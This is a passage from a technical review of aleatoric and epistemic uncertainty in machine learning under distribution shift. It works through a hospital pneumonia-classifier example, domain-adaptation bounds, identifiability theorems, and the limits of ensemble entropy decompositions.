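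Ordinary training data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Young tested this using a statistical model of curves with an unknown scale that matters only outside the range of the training data. As the number of training points grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty about a point just outside that range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The increase is tiny, but under the definition the uncertainty should have fallen.

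One objection to the theorem is that nobody means the definition so literally, and that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data. Young replies that this concedes the point, because one then has to specify which data. Young adds that many researchers act on the literal reading. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source, and some researchers validate their estimates by showing that they shrink as the dataset grows. Young's criticism of these practices is fair, but it doesn't apply to researchers who already use a broader definition. Jiménez and colleagues, for example, also count a better model or learning algorithm as a way of reducing epistemic uncertainty.

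The whole bit in Young's example is epistemic under some definitions but not others. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner who has narrowed the possibilities down to two models with opposite predictions. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum here. But Wimmer and colleagues have proposed axioms under which it shrinks as fewer models remain plausible, and by that standard it is close to zero. Young's theorem uses the disagreement measure. Someone who preferred the axioms would have to count most of the bit as neither epistemic nor aleatoric, so the axioms don't support dividing uncertainty into only those two kinds.

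Suppose a developer defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever labelled data from the second hospital would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that this amount depends on the process that generates the new data, which researchers usually don't know and so simulate with their model. The trusting developer would expect unlimited labels from the second hospital to remove 0.174 bits of uncertainty, the same number as before. If the true probability of illness is 0.9, the labels remove 0.177 bits, and if it is 0, they remove all 0.646. If it is 0.5, they increase the developer's uncertainty by 0.354 bits, because the outcome is more random than the developer believed. Nobody can tell which will happen until the labels arrive, so the Ghent argument applies to this definition too.

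### Is shift a third kind of uncertainty?

Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, argue for treating shift as a third source of uncertainty, "domain", alongside aleatoric and epistemic. They say the usual methods consider only p(y | x), the probability of an output y given an input x, and don't check whether x is a valid input. A lung classifier that receives an X-ray of a knee might therefore report a confident diagnosis. Aldoma and colleagues want developers to also model p(x | D), the plausibility of the input given the training data D. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution p(x, y | D), which they claim covers all sources of uncertainty.

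This would help with the knee, but not with the three hospitals. In all three, 10% of patients have the note about the portable machine, so p(x | D) is the same whether the prediction is safe or always wrong. The joint distribution doesn't help either, because D contains only patients from the first hospital. The claim to cover all sources is too strong when P(c | f) may have changed.

Jiménez and colleagues list five sources of epistemic uncertainty: a model class that is too limited, systematic error in training, the particular sample of data, randomness in the training procedure, and "distributional uncertainty", which they define by a change in the class probabilities given the features. Aldoma and colleagues use a similar term, "domain uncertainty", but theirs concerns unfamiliar features. A method that measures one may miss the other entirely, so a developer who reads that some software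 "accounts for distribution shift" should ask which it measures.

One can also argue that uncertainty due to shift is aleatoric. In the blog post *Distributional Uncertainty*, Williams considers an image classifier that knows three classes and receives a picture of something else. No amount of training would let it give the right answer, so Williams regards the uncertainty as aleatoric. If the developer adds a class called "undefined" and collects examples for it, the same uncertainty becomes reducible and therefore epistemic. Williams concludes that the type of uncertainty depends on how the developer has defined the model. The aleatoric label is attractive partly because methods for estimating aleatoric uncertainty often need to run the model only once. But to collect examples of "undefined" inputs, a developer who doesn't know P_test has to guess what those inputs will look like.

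According to Kirchhof and colleagues, the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen went further in 2009. They held that modellers choose whether to call an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic, and use the label to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce. A hospital that plans to label a month of X-rays could call its uncertainty about the portable machine epistemic, and a hospital with no such plan could call it aleatoric. This usage is consistent, but it can mislead. A radiologist who hears that the uncertainty is aleatoric may conclude that nothing more can be learned about these patients, when a few confirmed diagnoses might show that none of them has pneumonia.

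## What has been proved about judging a model without test labels?

These definitions give a developer no information about P_test(c | f). Learning theorists have mostly studied the consequences for accuracy, the share of a model's predictions that are right. Estimating accuracy is a more modest goal than estimating uncertainty, because accuracy is one number for a whole hospital and can be calculated from P_test. So if the available data leave accuracy undetermined, they leave P_test(c | f) undetermined too. Drawing conclusions about the two kinds of uncertainty takes more care, because a model's accuracy doesn't show how much of its error is due to chance.

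### Two sets of diagnoses for the same X-rays

Suppose the second hospital has run 1,000 different unlabelled X-rays through the software. The true diagnoses could match all 1,000 predictions, giving an accuracy of 1, or they could all be the opposite, giving an accuracy of 0. The X-rays, the training data and the model are the same in both cases. Changing the diagnoses one at a time produces every accuracy in between, in steps of 0.001. Without an assumption that links the two hospitals, we therefore cannot use the X-rays to rule out any of these accuracies.

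This proof holds for any classifier and any number of images. (With more than two classes, the second set can contain any class other than the predicted one.) It also shows how large the error in an estimate of accuracy can be. An estimate of 0.9 is off by 0.9 if every prediction is wrong. An estimate of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, while any other estimate can be. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is therefore 0.5, which a developer can give without looking at any X-rays.

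The proof supports the Ghent claim that nobody can work out how far P_model is from P_test. It doesn't support the claim about aleatoric uncertainty, because that uncertainty is zero for both sets of diagnoses if the image determines the diagnosis in each. That claim requires another case, in which every diagnosis is a fair coin toss unrelated to the X-ray. The aleatoric uncertainty is then 1 bit per patient, and the model is right about half the time. But the model would also be right half the time if the images determined every diagnosis and it got 500 of them wrong. Even a developer who learned that the accuracy was 0.5 therefore couldn't tell whether the aleatoric uncertainty was 0 bits or 1 bit per patient.

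### A bound with one term that needs labels

If the test error (one minus the accuracy) is unknown, an upper limit on it would still be useful. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved such a limit for classifiers with two classes:

test error ≤ training-domain error + ½ · divergence + λ.

The training-domain error is the classifier's error rate at the first hospital, which the developer can measure with held-out labelled data. The other two terms depend on the family of classifiers from which the developer chose this one, such as all linear classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree about some share of the patients at each hospital. Half the divergence is the largest difference between the two hospitals' shares, over all pairs of classifiers. Counting disagreements requires no diagnoses, so the developer can estimate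 the divergence from unlabelled X-rays from both hospitals. λ, the joint error of the best single classifier, is the lowest sum of error rates at the two hospitals that any member of the family achieves.

The proof is short. Call the developer's classifier h and the classifier with the lowest joint error g.

1. At the second hospital, h is wrong only about patients on whom g is wrong or h and g disagree. So the test error of h is at most the test error of g plus the rate at which they disagree there.
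2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement at the first hospital plus half the divergence.
3. When h and g disagree about a patient, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement at the first hospital is at most the sum of their errors there.

Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of g make up λ.

With finite samples, the theorem has a further term for the error in estimating the divergence. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers that judge whether a review is positive from 1,600 common words and word pairs. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each product type and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews from each product type. They acknowledge that they have far too little data for the bound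 to give meaningful numbers, so they use it as a qualitative guide. It worked well as a guide when they tested classifiers on clothing reviews, because those trained on product types with a larger approximate divergence from clothing made more errors.

A developer can't estimate λ without labels from the second hospital, however much other data they have, because the estimate depends on the error of g there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues remark that someone with enough of these labels wouldn't need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. For the reviews, they treat λ as negligible and expect one classifier to work for all products, because people praise books and kitchenware in much the same words. This judgement is reasonable, but it comes from knowing English rather than from the unlabelled reviews.

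The three hospitals with the portable X-ray machine differ in a way that is hidden in λ. Suppose only the patients with the note differ between hospitals, and the family contains every classifier that uses the note. The divergence is zero because 10% of patients have the note at every hospital. The model predicts "sick" for patients with the note and "healthy" for the rest, and its error at the first hospital is 0.12.

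| P_test(sick given f) | λ | Bound on test error | True test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Everything the developer can measure is the same in all three rows. A large λ can mean that the hospitals conflict or that the diagnoses are noisy. In the first row the hospitals are identical, and λ is 0.24 only because it counts the best classifier's error of 0.12, which is all due to chance, once for each hospital. The bound agrees with the Ghent argument that part of the test error can't be estimated from unlabelled data, but it doesn't help to divide that error into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It also can't prove that anything is impossible, because a better method might not need λ.

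### Why covariate shift is not enough

In general, no method can do without it, as *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved. The paper considers a learner that must produce a classifier for the test distribution from labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. It examines three assumptions: that the divergence is small, that λ is small, and that only covariate shift has occurred. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for successful learning, but covariate shift with only one of them is not, whatever the learning algorithm.

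To put their construction in hospital terms, suppose the only feature is the patient's temperature, and each classifier is a cut-off that puts everyone below it in one class and everyone else in the other. Temperature readings at the first hospital always end in an odd digit and those at the second in an even digit, but the temperatures are otherwise distributed in the same way. All patients at the first hospital are healthy, while those at the second are either all healthy or all sick.

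Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no temperature occurs at both hospitals and so no class probability has changed. The divergence is tiny, since any range of temperatures contains almost the same share of patients at each hospital. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it produces, the test errors in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. If all the patients at the second hospital are sick, no cut-off does well at both hospitals, so λ is close to 1. The assumption of a small λ excludes this situation.

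Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that a small λ and covariate shift are not enough either. In their example, all the test cases fall in a narrow range that is rare in the training data. Whether the patients in that range are sick or healthy, some cut-off does well at both hospitals, because mistakes about so few patients add little to the error at the first hospital. But the right cut-off depends on whether they are sick or healthy, which the learner cannot determine.

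They also examine reweighting, in which a developer gives more weight to the training cases that resemble the test inputs. Reweighting lowers the test error from 1 to 0 in one of their examples and raises it from 0 to 1 in another. A learner would receive the same data in both, so the developer could not tell which effect to expect.

Real hospitals don't divide the possible temperatures between them, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the same phenomena would occur if every missing value had a very small frequency. This is true for a dataset of fixed size, which would almost certainly miss such rare values. With unlimited labelled data from the first hospital, however, the learner would eventually see patients with even last digits, and under covariate shift it could then infer the diagnoses at the second hospital. So the test probabilities, which are not identifiable when the hospitals'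 feature values don't overlap, become identifiable but hard to estimate when they overlap slightly.

Real datasets can have almost no overlap, like the Ghent data on 649 students, in which nearly every combination of features is unique. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that when the same case is unlikely to appear in both samples, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that even under very strong assumptions, the necessary sample sizes grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also showed that in some settings most of the sample can be unlabelled test inputs, which are usually cheaper.

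Covariate shift is an exception to the Ghent argument only for combinations of features that occur in training, and these theorems show how much that condition matters. Detavernier and De Bock point out that the predicted class is arbitrary for a combination with probability zero under the model, and that practitioners typically avoid this case. A model can avoid it by giving unseen combinations a small positive probability, but without relevant data, their class probabilities come from the modelling assumptions.

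The theorems are about learning a good classifier rather than scoring an existing one. The construction also applies to scoring, because any fixed classifier's errors in the two cases add up to 1. It doesn't address the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because the temperature determines the diagnosis in both cases, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Young's 2026 theorem about a hidden coin toss is closer to that question. It also uses two labellings of unseen cases that fit the training data equally well, but it concerns the learner's uncertainty instead of its error.

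### When accuracy requires the class probabilities

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the developer knows P_train completely and also knows P_test(f), the distribution of the test inputs, so sample size is not a limitation. It proves that the test accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible P_test(c | f), the distribution of labels given inputs.

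Anyone who has P_test(c | f) and P_test(f) can calculate the accuracy of any classifier, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose two versions of P_test(c | f) are still possible. A patient with features f is sick with probability p(f) in one version and q(f) in the other. One possible classifier predicts "healthy" wherever p(f) is greater than q(f), and "sick" wherever it is smaller. For every patient on whom the versions differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under p than under q. Its overall error rate is therefore higher under p, by the average of |p(f) − q(f)| over all patients. The developer can't tell which version is correct, and so can't determine this classifier's accuracy.

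Garg and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that identifying the accuracy is as hard as identifying the optimal predictor. They prove something slightly stronger, because knowing the optimal predictor is not enough to determine the accuracy. The optimal predictor depends only on which class is more probable, so it predicts "sick" whether a patient's probability of illness is 0.6 or 0.9. A classifier that predicts "sick" for such patients is 60% accurate in the first case and 90% accurate in the second.

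This makes it the theorem closest to the Ghent argument, because both Ghent uncertainties also depend on P_test(c | f). With two classes, the connection is almost exact. The aleatoric entropy and the divergence add up to the expected log loss. If the model assigns 0.9 to illness and the true probability is p, the sum is 0.152p + 3.322(1 − p) bits, so the sum determines p. A developer who knew both uncertainties for every patient could therefore work out P_test(c | f), and from it the accuracy of every classifier. The exception is a model that assigns exactly 0.5, for which the sum is always 1 bit. Conversely, someone who could identify the accuracy of every classifier would, by the theorem, have P_test(c | f) and could calculate both uncertainties. Detavernier and De Bock's claim that epistemic uncertainty cannot be quantified without labelled test data is therefore as well supported as Garg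 and colleagues' result, and it needs the same proviso about assumptions.

However, the theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, and the proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two versions. A hospital cares about the accuracy of the one classifier it has bought, which may be easier to find. As an extreme case, suppose the software predicts "no pneumonia" for everyone. If the hospital knows that 20% of its patients have pneumonia, it knows that the accuracy is 80% without knowing which patients are sick. That figure helps little with the aleatoric uncertainty, which could still average anything from 0 to 0.722 bits per patient.

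The theorem implies that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a classification problem in which the same data fit both covariate shift and label shift. The same can happen with the portable X-ray machine. Suppose 20% of the second hospital's patients have the note, up from 10% at the first. Under covariate shift, patients with the same record are as likely to be sick as before, and the model classifies 88.2% of patients correctly. Under label shift, more patients have the note because more have pneumonia. The share of sick patients must then have risen from 20% to 42.9%, and the model classifies only 75.7% of patients correctly. The aleatoric entropy for a patient without the note is 0.54 bits under covariate shift and 0.87 bits under label shift. Both assumptions are standard, and the unlabelled X-rays fit both exactly.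 Garg and colleagues still propose a method for predicting accuracy from unlabelled inputs, and accept that it must fail under some shifts.

### A limit that holds without any shift

Some obstacles remain even with labelled data from the right distribution. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution and that the training cases have labels. She considers procedures that give an interval for each new patient's probability of illness. Whatever the distribution is, the interval must contain the true probability at least 95% of the time, on average over training sets and new patients. She proves that if no exact combination of features ever repeats, such intervals can't become short, however large the training set.

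The thousand held-out patients who all had different features posed the same problem. A statistician could not tell from their labels whether everyone had a 90% chance of being sick or the features determined every diagnosis. The intervals have to contain 0.9 in the first population and 0 or 1 in the second, so the statistician has to allow for both.

By Barber's first theorem, any procedure that is valid for the probability must also produce intervals that contain the patient's actual label (1 for sick, 0 for healthy) at least 95% of the time. If every patient has a 90% chance of being sick, the interval has to include 1 at least 94% of the time and 0 at least half of the time.

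Her second theorem gives the shortest possible average length. Suppose every patient has the same probability of illness, and let t be the probability of the rarer outcome and α the permitted failure rate, here 0.05. The average length is at least 1 − α/(2t) if t is greater than α, and at least t/(2α) otherwise.

| True probability of illness | Minimum average length of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
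| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 |

The formula doesn't include sample size. Barber also constructs a procedure whose intervals approach the minimum length when the class probabilities can be learned, so the limit doesn't come merely from the method of proof. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 patients were sick and the interval ran from 0.88 to 0.92, but all the patients had the same note and no other features. If each patient's record is unique, an interval of average length for a probability of 0.9 might run from 0.25 to 1, which allows any aleatoric entropy from 0 to 1 bit.

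Barber's theorem is the most directly relevant to aleatoric uncertainty in this section, because it concerns the class probabilities of individual patients rather than accuracy. It supports Detavernier and De Bock's complaint in December 2025 that aleatoric uncertainty is very hard to estimate even assuming no shift. It also makes the difficulty more precise, because an estimate from a large dataset may well be close to the true class probabilities, but no finite dataset can guarantee this without assumptions. The theorem has no bearing on whether the second hospital resembles the first.

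The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the Ghent papers, because they assume that each feature has finitely many values, so combinations can repeat. This makes little practical difference for data like the students' records, and *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) covers cases between discrete and continuous features. If the uncertainty lies in how doctors label a case, a hospital could also create repeats by collecting several independent labels for it.

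The more important limit is the requirement that intervals be valid under every distribution, including populations with highly irregular patterns of illness. Most doctors would accept that patients with similar measurements have similar chances of being sick. Under this assumption, the class probabilities can be learned, but often very slowly. For a standard method that averages the outcomes of the most similar patients, Barber gives a typical error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of patients and d is the number of features. Halving the error takes eight times as many patients with one feature, and 2³¹ (about two billion) times as many with 29 features. Models with stronger assumptions learn much faster, but their intervals are no longer valid if those assumptions are wrong.

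## What do standard uncertainty scores report when the distribution shifts?

Barber's theorem limits what a procedure can guarantee, but most software that reports an uncertainty score with each prediction offers no guarantee. The scores usually come from a few short formulas, and we can check directly that these do not depend on P_test.

### The formulas

The simplest score is one minus the probability of the predicted class, written ĉ:

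u_max(f) = 1 − P_model(ĉ | f).

If P_model equaled P_test, this score would be the probability that the prediction is wrong. Another common score, u_H(f), is the Shannon entropy of P_model(c | f).

Both scores need only one model, and Detavernier and De Bock describe both as attempts to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty as well, practitioners train an ensemble of M models and measure how much they disagree. Detavernier and De Bock train ten, each on a bootstrap sample. This is a dataset of the same size as the training set, drawn from it at random with replacement, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. Let P_i be the class probabilities that model i gives for a case with features f, P_av their average over the models, and H the entropy. The uncertainty then splits as follows:

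- total: u_t(f) = H(P_av)
- aleatoric: u_a(f) = (1/M) · Σ H(P_i)
- epistemic: u_e(f) = u_t(f) − u_a(f)

Suppose two models both give a patient a 0.5 probability of pneumonia. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric, because each model's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. If one model instead gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But each model's entropy is now only 0.469 bits, so the aleatoric score is 0.469 bits and the epistemic score is the remaining 0.531 bits. The epistemic score can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the models give the same probabilities.

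The same formulas work for other ways of producing several models. A deep ensemble trains several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, switching off random parts of it each time so that the answers differ. Bayesian methods sample models according to how plausible they are given the training data.

The training data, the learning procedure (with its random choices) and the patient's features determine the probabilities P_i, and every score is calculated from those probabilities alone. Apart from any randomness in the method, two patients with the same features therefore get the same scores wherever they are treated, so the scores can change at a new hospital only if its patients have different features.

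### The same scores in all three hospitals

In the example of the portable X-ray machine, 90% of the first hospital's patients with the note have pneumonia. At the second hospital, the figure may be 90%, 50% or 0%. If an ensemble of five models gives these patients pneumonia probabilities of 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the total score is 0.469 bits, the aleatoric score is 0.467 and the epistemic score is 0.002.

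The second hospital gets these numbers in all three cases, although the true aleatoric entropy can be anything from 0 to 1 bit and the divergence can be as large as 3.322 bits. An epistemic score of 0.002 is about right if the second hospital uses its machine as the first does, and far too low otherwise. The simplest score is also the same in all three cases, at 0.1 for every patient with the note, although the share of wrong predictions is 10%, 50% or 100%.

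Suppose each model simply records the share of sick patients among those with the note in its bootstrap sample. If n training patients have the note and a share p of them are sick, the recorded share varies between bootstrap samples with a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. For small disagreements, the epistemic score is roughly this variance divided by 2 · ln 2 · p(1 − p). The p(1 − p) cancels, so the score is about 0.72/n bits, which depends on how many training patients have the note but not on the share who are sick. With 100 such patients the score is about 0.007 bits, and with 10,000 it is about 0.00007.

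For these models, then, the epistemic score effectively counts how many relevant patients the first hospital had. This is useful because a developer may not realise that only a handful of training patients had the note. But the count contains no information about the second hospital.

A hospital that tracks its average score from month to month would also miss a concept shift that affects only familiar inputs. In all three cases 10% of patients have the note, so the averages and even the complete lists of scores are the same.

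### When disagreement does rise

Ensembles are more informative about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the first hospital treats only adults and the second also admits children. The training data push the networks towards similar predictions for adults but do not determine their predictions for a six-year-old. One network might give a probability of 0.2 and another 0.8. The total uncertainty is then 1 bit, of which 0.722 is aleatoric and 0.278 epistemic. This epistemic score gives a radiologist good reason to look at the child's X-ray.

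The score still doesn't measure the error. If half of such children are sick, the averaged prediction of 0.5 is exactly right, even though the models disagree. Models can also agree about an unfamiliar patient for a bad reason, such as a shared assumption. Ten naive Bayes classifiers all multiply the evidence from each symptom in the same way, so they may all be wrong by a similar amount on a new combination of symptoms.

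Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested how much this kind of detection depends on distance from the training data. They trained 17 methods on white wine data, then used the epistemic scores to separate red wines from unseen white wines, measuring success by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. An ensemble of neural networks reached 0.968, and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model of smooth functions) reached 0.979. A simple measure of distance from the training data did slightly better, at 0.982.

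Wizgall and colleagues then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The red wines still had unusual combinations of properties, and a classifier trained on labelled examples of both colours could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.954. But the Gaussian process fell to 0.566, and the best method, the ensemble of networks, reached only 0.666. The ranking of the methods also changed. So a developer who has shown that a score detects one kind of unfamiliar input can't assume it will detect another. The patients with the note are even harder to detect, because their features are the same at both hospitals and no detector could separate them.

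The best-known experiments on uncertainty under shift also use inputs that look unfamiliar. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They then tested the networks on images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by predicted probability and averaged the gap between each group's predicted probability and its share of correct predictions.

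Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence using held-out labelled data, gave good calibration on clean images but much worse calibration on strongly distorted ones. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under strong distortion, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come merely from size.

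These results are good evidence that ensembles help when images become harder to recognise, but the experiment's design favours ensembles. Blurring a photograph of a dog can make the networks' predictions differ without changing the correct label. Ovadia and colleagues could also measure calibration only because they had the true labels of the distorted images. In a separate test, they trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them images from a different dataset, none of which belonged to any of the ten digit classes. Most methods still made confident predictions.

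### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement between models also does not reflect any error they share, with or without a shift. In the curve-fitting experiment by Jiménez and colleagues (ICML 2026), the shared error was counted in the aleatoric score.

Jiménez and colleagues' demonstration concerns models that predict a number and learn its variance. For classifiers, the direction of the distortion depends on whether the model is calibrated. When a calibrated model gives patients a 0.9 probability of illness, 90% of them are sick, so the model's average entropy equals its average log loss. The expected log loss is the true aleatoric entropy plus the divergence between the true and predicted distributions. So on average, a calibrated classifier counts this entire divergence as aleatoric uncertainty, as Jiménez and colleagues would predict.

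An overconfident classifier can make the aleatoric score too low instead of too high. Suppose pneumonia starts at even odds, and fever and a fast pulse are each three times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. If the two always occur together, a patient with both has odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice and arrives at 9 to 1, or 0.9. Every model in a naive Bayes ensemble makes this mistake, so the aleatoric score is about 0.469 bits when the true entropy is 0.811. The epistemic score again misses the shared error and is close to zero, although the real divergence is 0.133 bits.

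Jiménez and colleagues also found that ensembles miss part of the variance they are supposed to measure. The networks in a deep ensemble learn from the same dataset and differ only in the random choices made during training. Their disagreement therefore measures the effect of those choices, but not how much the predictions would change with another sample of patients. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets from a known process and trained ten networks on each. The variance across the 200 networks was larger than the estimate from an ordinary ensemble of ten. Bootstrap ensembles also vary the data, but they still underestimated the full variance in these experiments.

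Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic scores as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. This is a sensible warning against trusting low scores, but the score isn't a strict lower bound on the error. In the example of the six-year-old, the epistemic score was 0.278 bits even though the averaged prediction had no error.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that disagreement can be trustworthy under a condition he calls epistemic calibration. An ensemble that predicts whether patients are sick is epistemically calibrated if, for every set of predictions its members produce, the average prediction equals the share of patients with that set who are sick. Hoarau measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the predictions, and proves that under this condition it equals the average squared gap between the individual predictions and the true share.

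The reason is a standard identity:

average squared gap = variance + (average prediction − true share)².

Suppose two models predict 0.8 and 1.0 for patients with the note. The average is 0.9 and the variance is 0.01. If 90% of these patients are sick, the average squared gap between the predictions and the true rate is also 0.01, so the ensemble passes the test. If 50% are sick the gap is 0.17, and if none are sick it is 0.82, so the ensemble fails badly in both cases. The variance is 0.01 in all three cases, so a developer needs labelled patients from the second hospital to find out which one applies.

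Hoarau rightly describes his result as complementary to that of Jiménez and colleagues. He compares predictions with the share of sick patients in a group that receives the same predictions, while Jiménez and colleagues compare them with the true probability for each patient. An ensemble can satisfy Hoarau's condition on the thousand held-out patients from the earlier example whether its errors there come from chance or from a failure to learn. Epistemic calibration therefore shows only that the scores are right on average for such a group.

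Some methods met the condition much more closely than others. Hoarau turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks and estimated each method's epistemic calibration error. Monte Carlo dropout and a related method did well, while random forests, ensembles of decision trees, did worst among the methods that suit his definition. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data that matched its assumptions, but poorly calibrated on CIFAR-10. These tests involved no distribution shift, so they show how a method behaves at the first hospital.

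### Limits of the entropy formulas

Using entropy to split the uncertainty causes other problems. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, listed properties that uncertainty scores should have and found that the entropy formulas lack some of them. One such property is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest for someone who considers every probability of illness between 0 and 1 equally plausible.

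For that person, the total is 1 bit and the average entropy is about 0.721 bits, so the epistemic score is about 0.279 bits. A doctor who has narrowed the probability down to exactly 0 or exactly 1, like the learner with two opposite models, knows more but has a higher epistemic score of 1 bit.

One can defend the formula as a measure of how much uncertainty about the diagnosis would fall, on average, if someone revealed the true probability. The doctor would then know the diagnosis and gain a whole bit, whereas the first person would usually still be unsure of it. This quantity is coherent, but it isn't a general measure of ignorance.

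Wimmer and colleagues also support the Ghent argument by pointing out that the aleatoric score is an average over the learner's beliefs, so any ignorance in those beliefs affects it. The score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. This criticism applies even without a shift, and a shift adds another reason the beliefs may be wrong.

Small ensembles are also limited in the scores they can produce. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic scores are impossible with a finite number of models, whatever the models predict. For example, if two models are both completely certain about a choice between two classes, the epistemic score is 0 when they agree and 1 bit when they disagree. Any score in between requires some aleatoric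 uncertainty.

The restriction matters most for confident predictions. Suppose five networks give pneumonia an average probability of 0.01. The epistemic score is highest when four networks give 0 and the fifth gives 0.05, but it is still only 0.024 bits, compared with 0.057 bits for the aleatoric score. Five networks with this average therefore always have a lower epistemic score than aleatoric score, even if all the real doubt comes from a lack of data. A hundred networks could have the same average with 99 giving 0 and one giving 1, which would make the aleatoric score zero and the epistemic score 0.081 bits.

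Christensen and colleagues prove the boundary of the impossible region for two classes and conjecture it for more. With N models, the region covers only aleatoric scores of at most 1/N bits, which is 0.2 bits for five models and 0.01 bits for a hundred. They suggest that this restriction partly explains epistemic collapse, the tendency of epistemic scores to shrink as networks get larger. Larger networks make more confident predictions, for which the formula keeps the epistemic score below the aleatoric one.

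They tested this using networks of 4 million to 41 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. The epistemic and aleatoric scores both fell as the networks grew, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20% in the largest. Some decline is reasonable, since the larger networks were also more accurate and better at detecting images from classes left out of training. But the aleatoric score often detected such images better than the epistemic score, which in theory should be the better detector.

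Adding networks to the ensemble raised the epistemic share, partly because small ensembles understate disagreement on average. After correcting for this bias, the average epistemic score stayed mostly flat as the ensemble grew. Christensen and colleagues accept that collapse has causes other than the impossible region. They cite another explanation, that a very large network may act like an ensemble internally, averaging out differences that would otherwise appear between networks.

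Collapse also appears on medical images from unfamiliar equipment. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) studied software that outlines structures such as tumours by classifying each pixel. They combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five approaches to epistemic uncertainty, one of which left it unmodelled. They tested the 19 workable combinations on lung scans, head and neck scans, and retinal photographs that several experts had outlined independently.

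For the retina, models were trained on photographs from one brand of camera and tested on photographs from two others. For the scans, noise and similar faults were added to the test images. In every model with an epistemic component, the average epistemic score on the shifted images was less than a fifth of the aleatoric score. A hospital that took this split literally would conclude that most of the doubt about images from a new camera was due to chance, and that collecting images from that camera was hardly worthwhile. The experiment can't show what the correct ratio is, because experts also disagree about where a structure ends. But the ratio was this low for all of these methods on images chosen to be unfamiliar, which is a good reason not to use it to decide where to collect data.

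The scores were more useful for detecting the unfamiliar images, which only requires the epistemic score to be higher for those images than for familiar ones. Ensembles of five networks detected unfamiliar images best, and an ensemble of ordinary networks was the best choice overall. Christensen and colleagues tried multiplying the epistemic score by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric score. This did not improve the total, so the collapse seems to involve more than a wrong scale.

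### Comparing the scores with a known answer

Researchers cannot directly check whether a score equals the true uncertainty on real data, so they usually test it on a related task, such as detecting unfamiliar images. Wizgall and colleagues instead built datasets for which they knew the true uncertainty. They kept the features from 13 real datasets and generated new outcomes by drawing functions at random from a known distribution and adding known noise. For any training set, they could then calculate which functions remained plausible and how uncertain a learner with that data should be.

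They call their measure of total uncertainty posterior risk, the model's expected loss averaged over the functions that remain plausible. The part that would remain even if someone knew the function is aleatoric. With squared error as the loss, the epistemic part is the sum of two terms:

epistemic part = variance of the plausible functions + (model's prediction − their average)².

Posterior risk counts both the lack of data and the model's flaws as epistemic uncertainty. Two other definitions each miss one of these. Measuring only the spread of the models gives a very low value when they agree on a bad prediction, and measuring only the distance from the truth gives zero for a lucky guess made with hardly any data.

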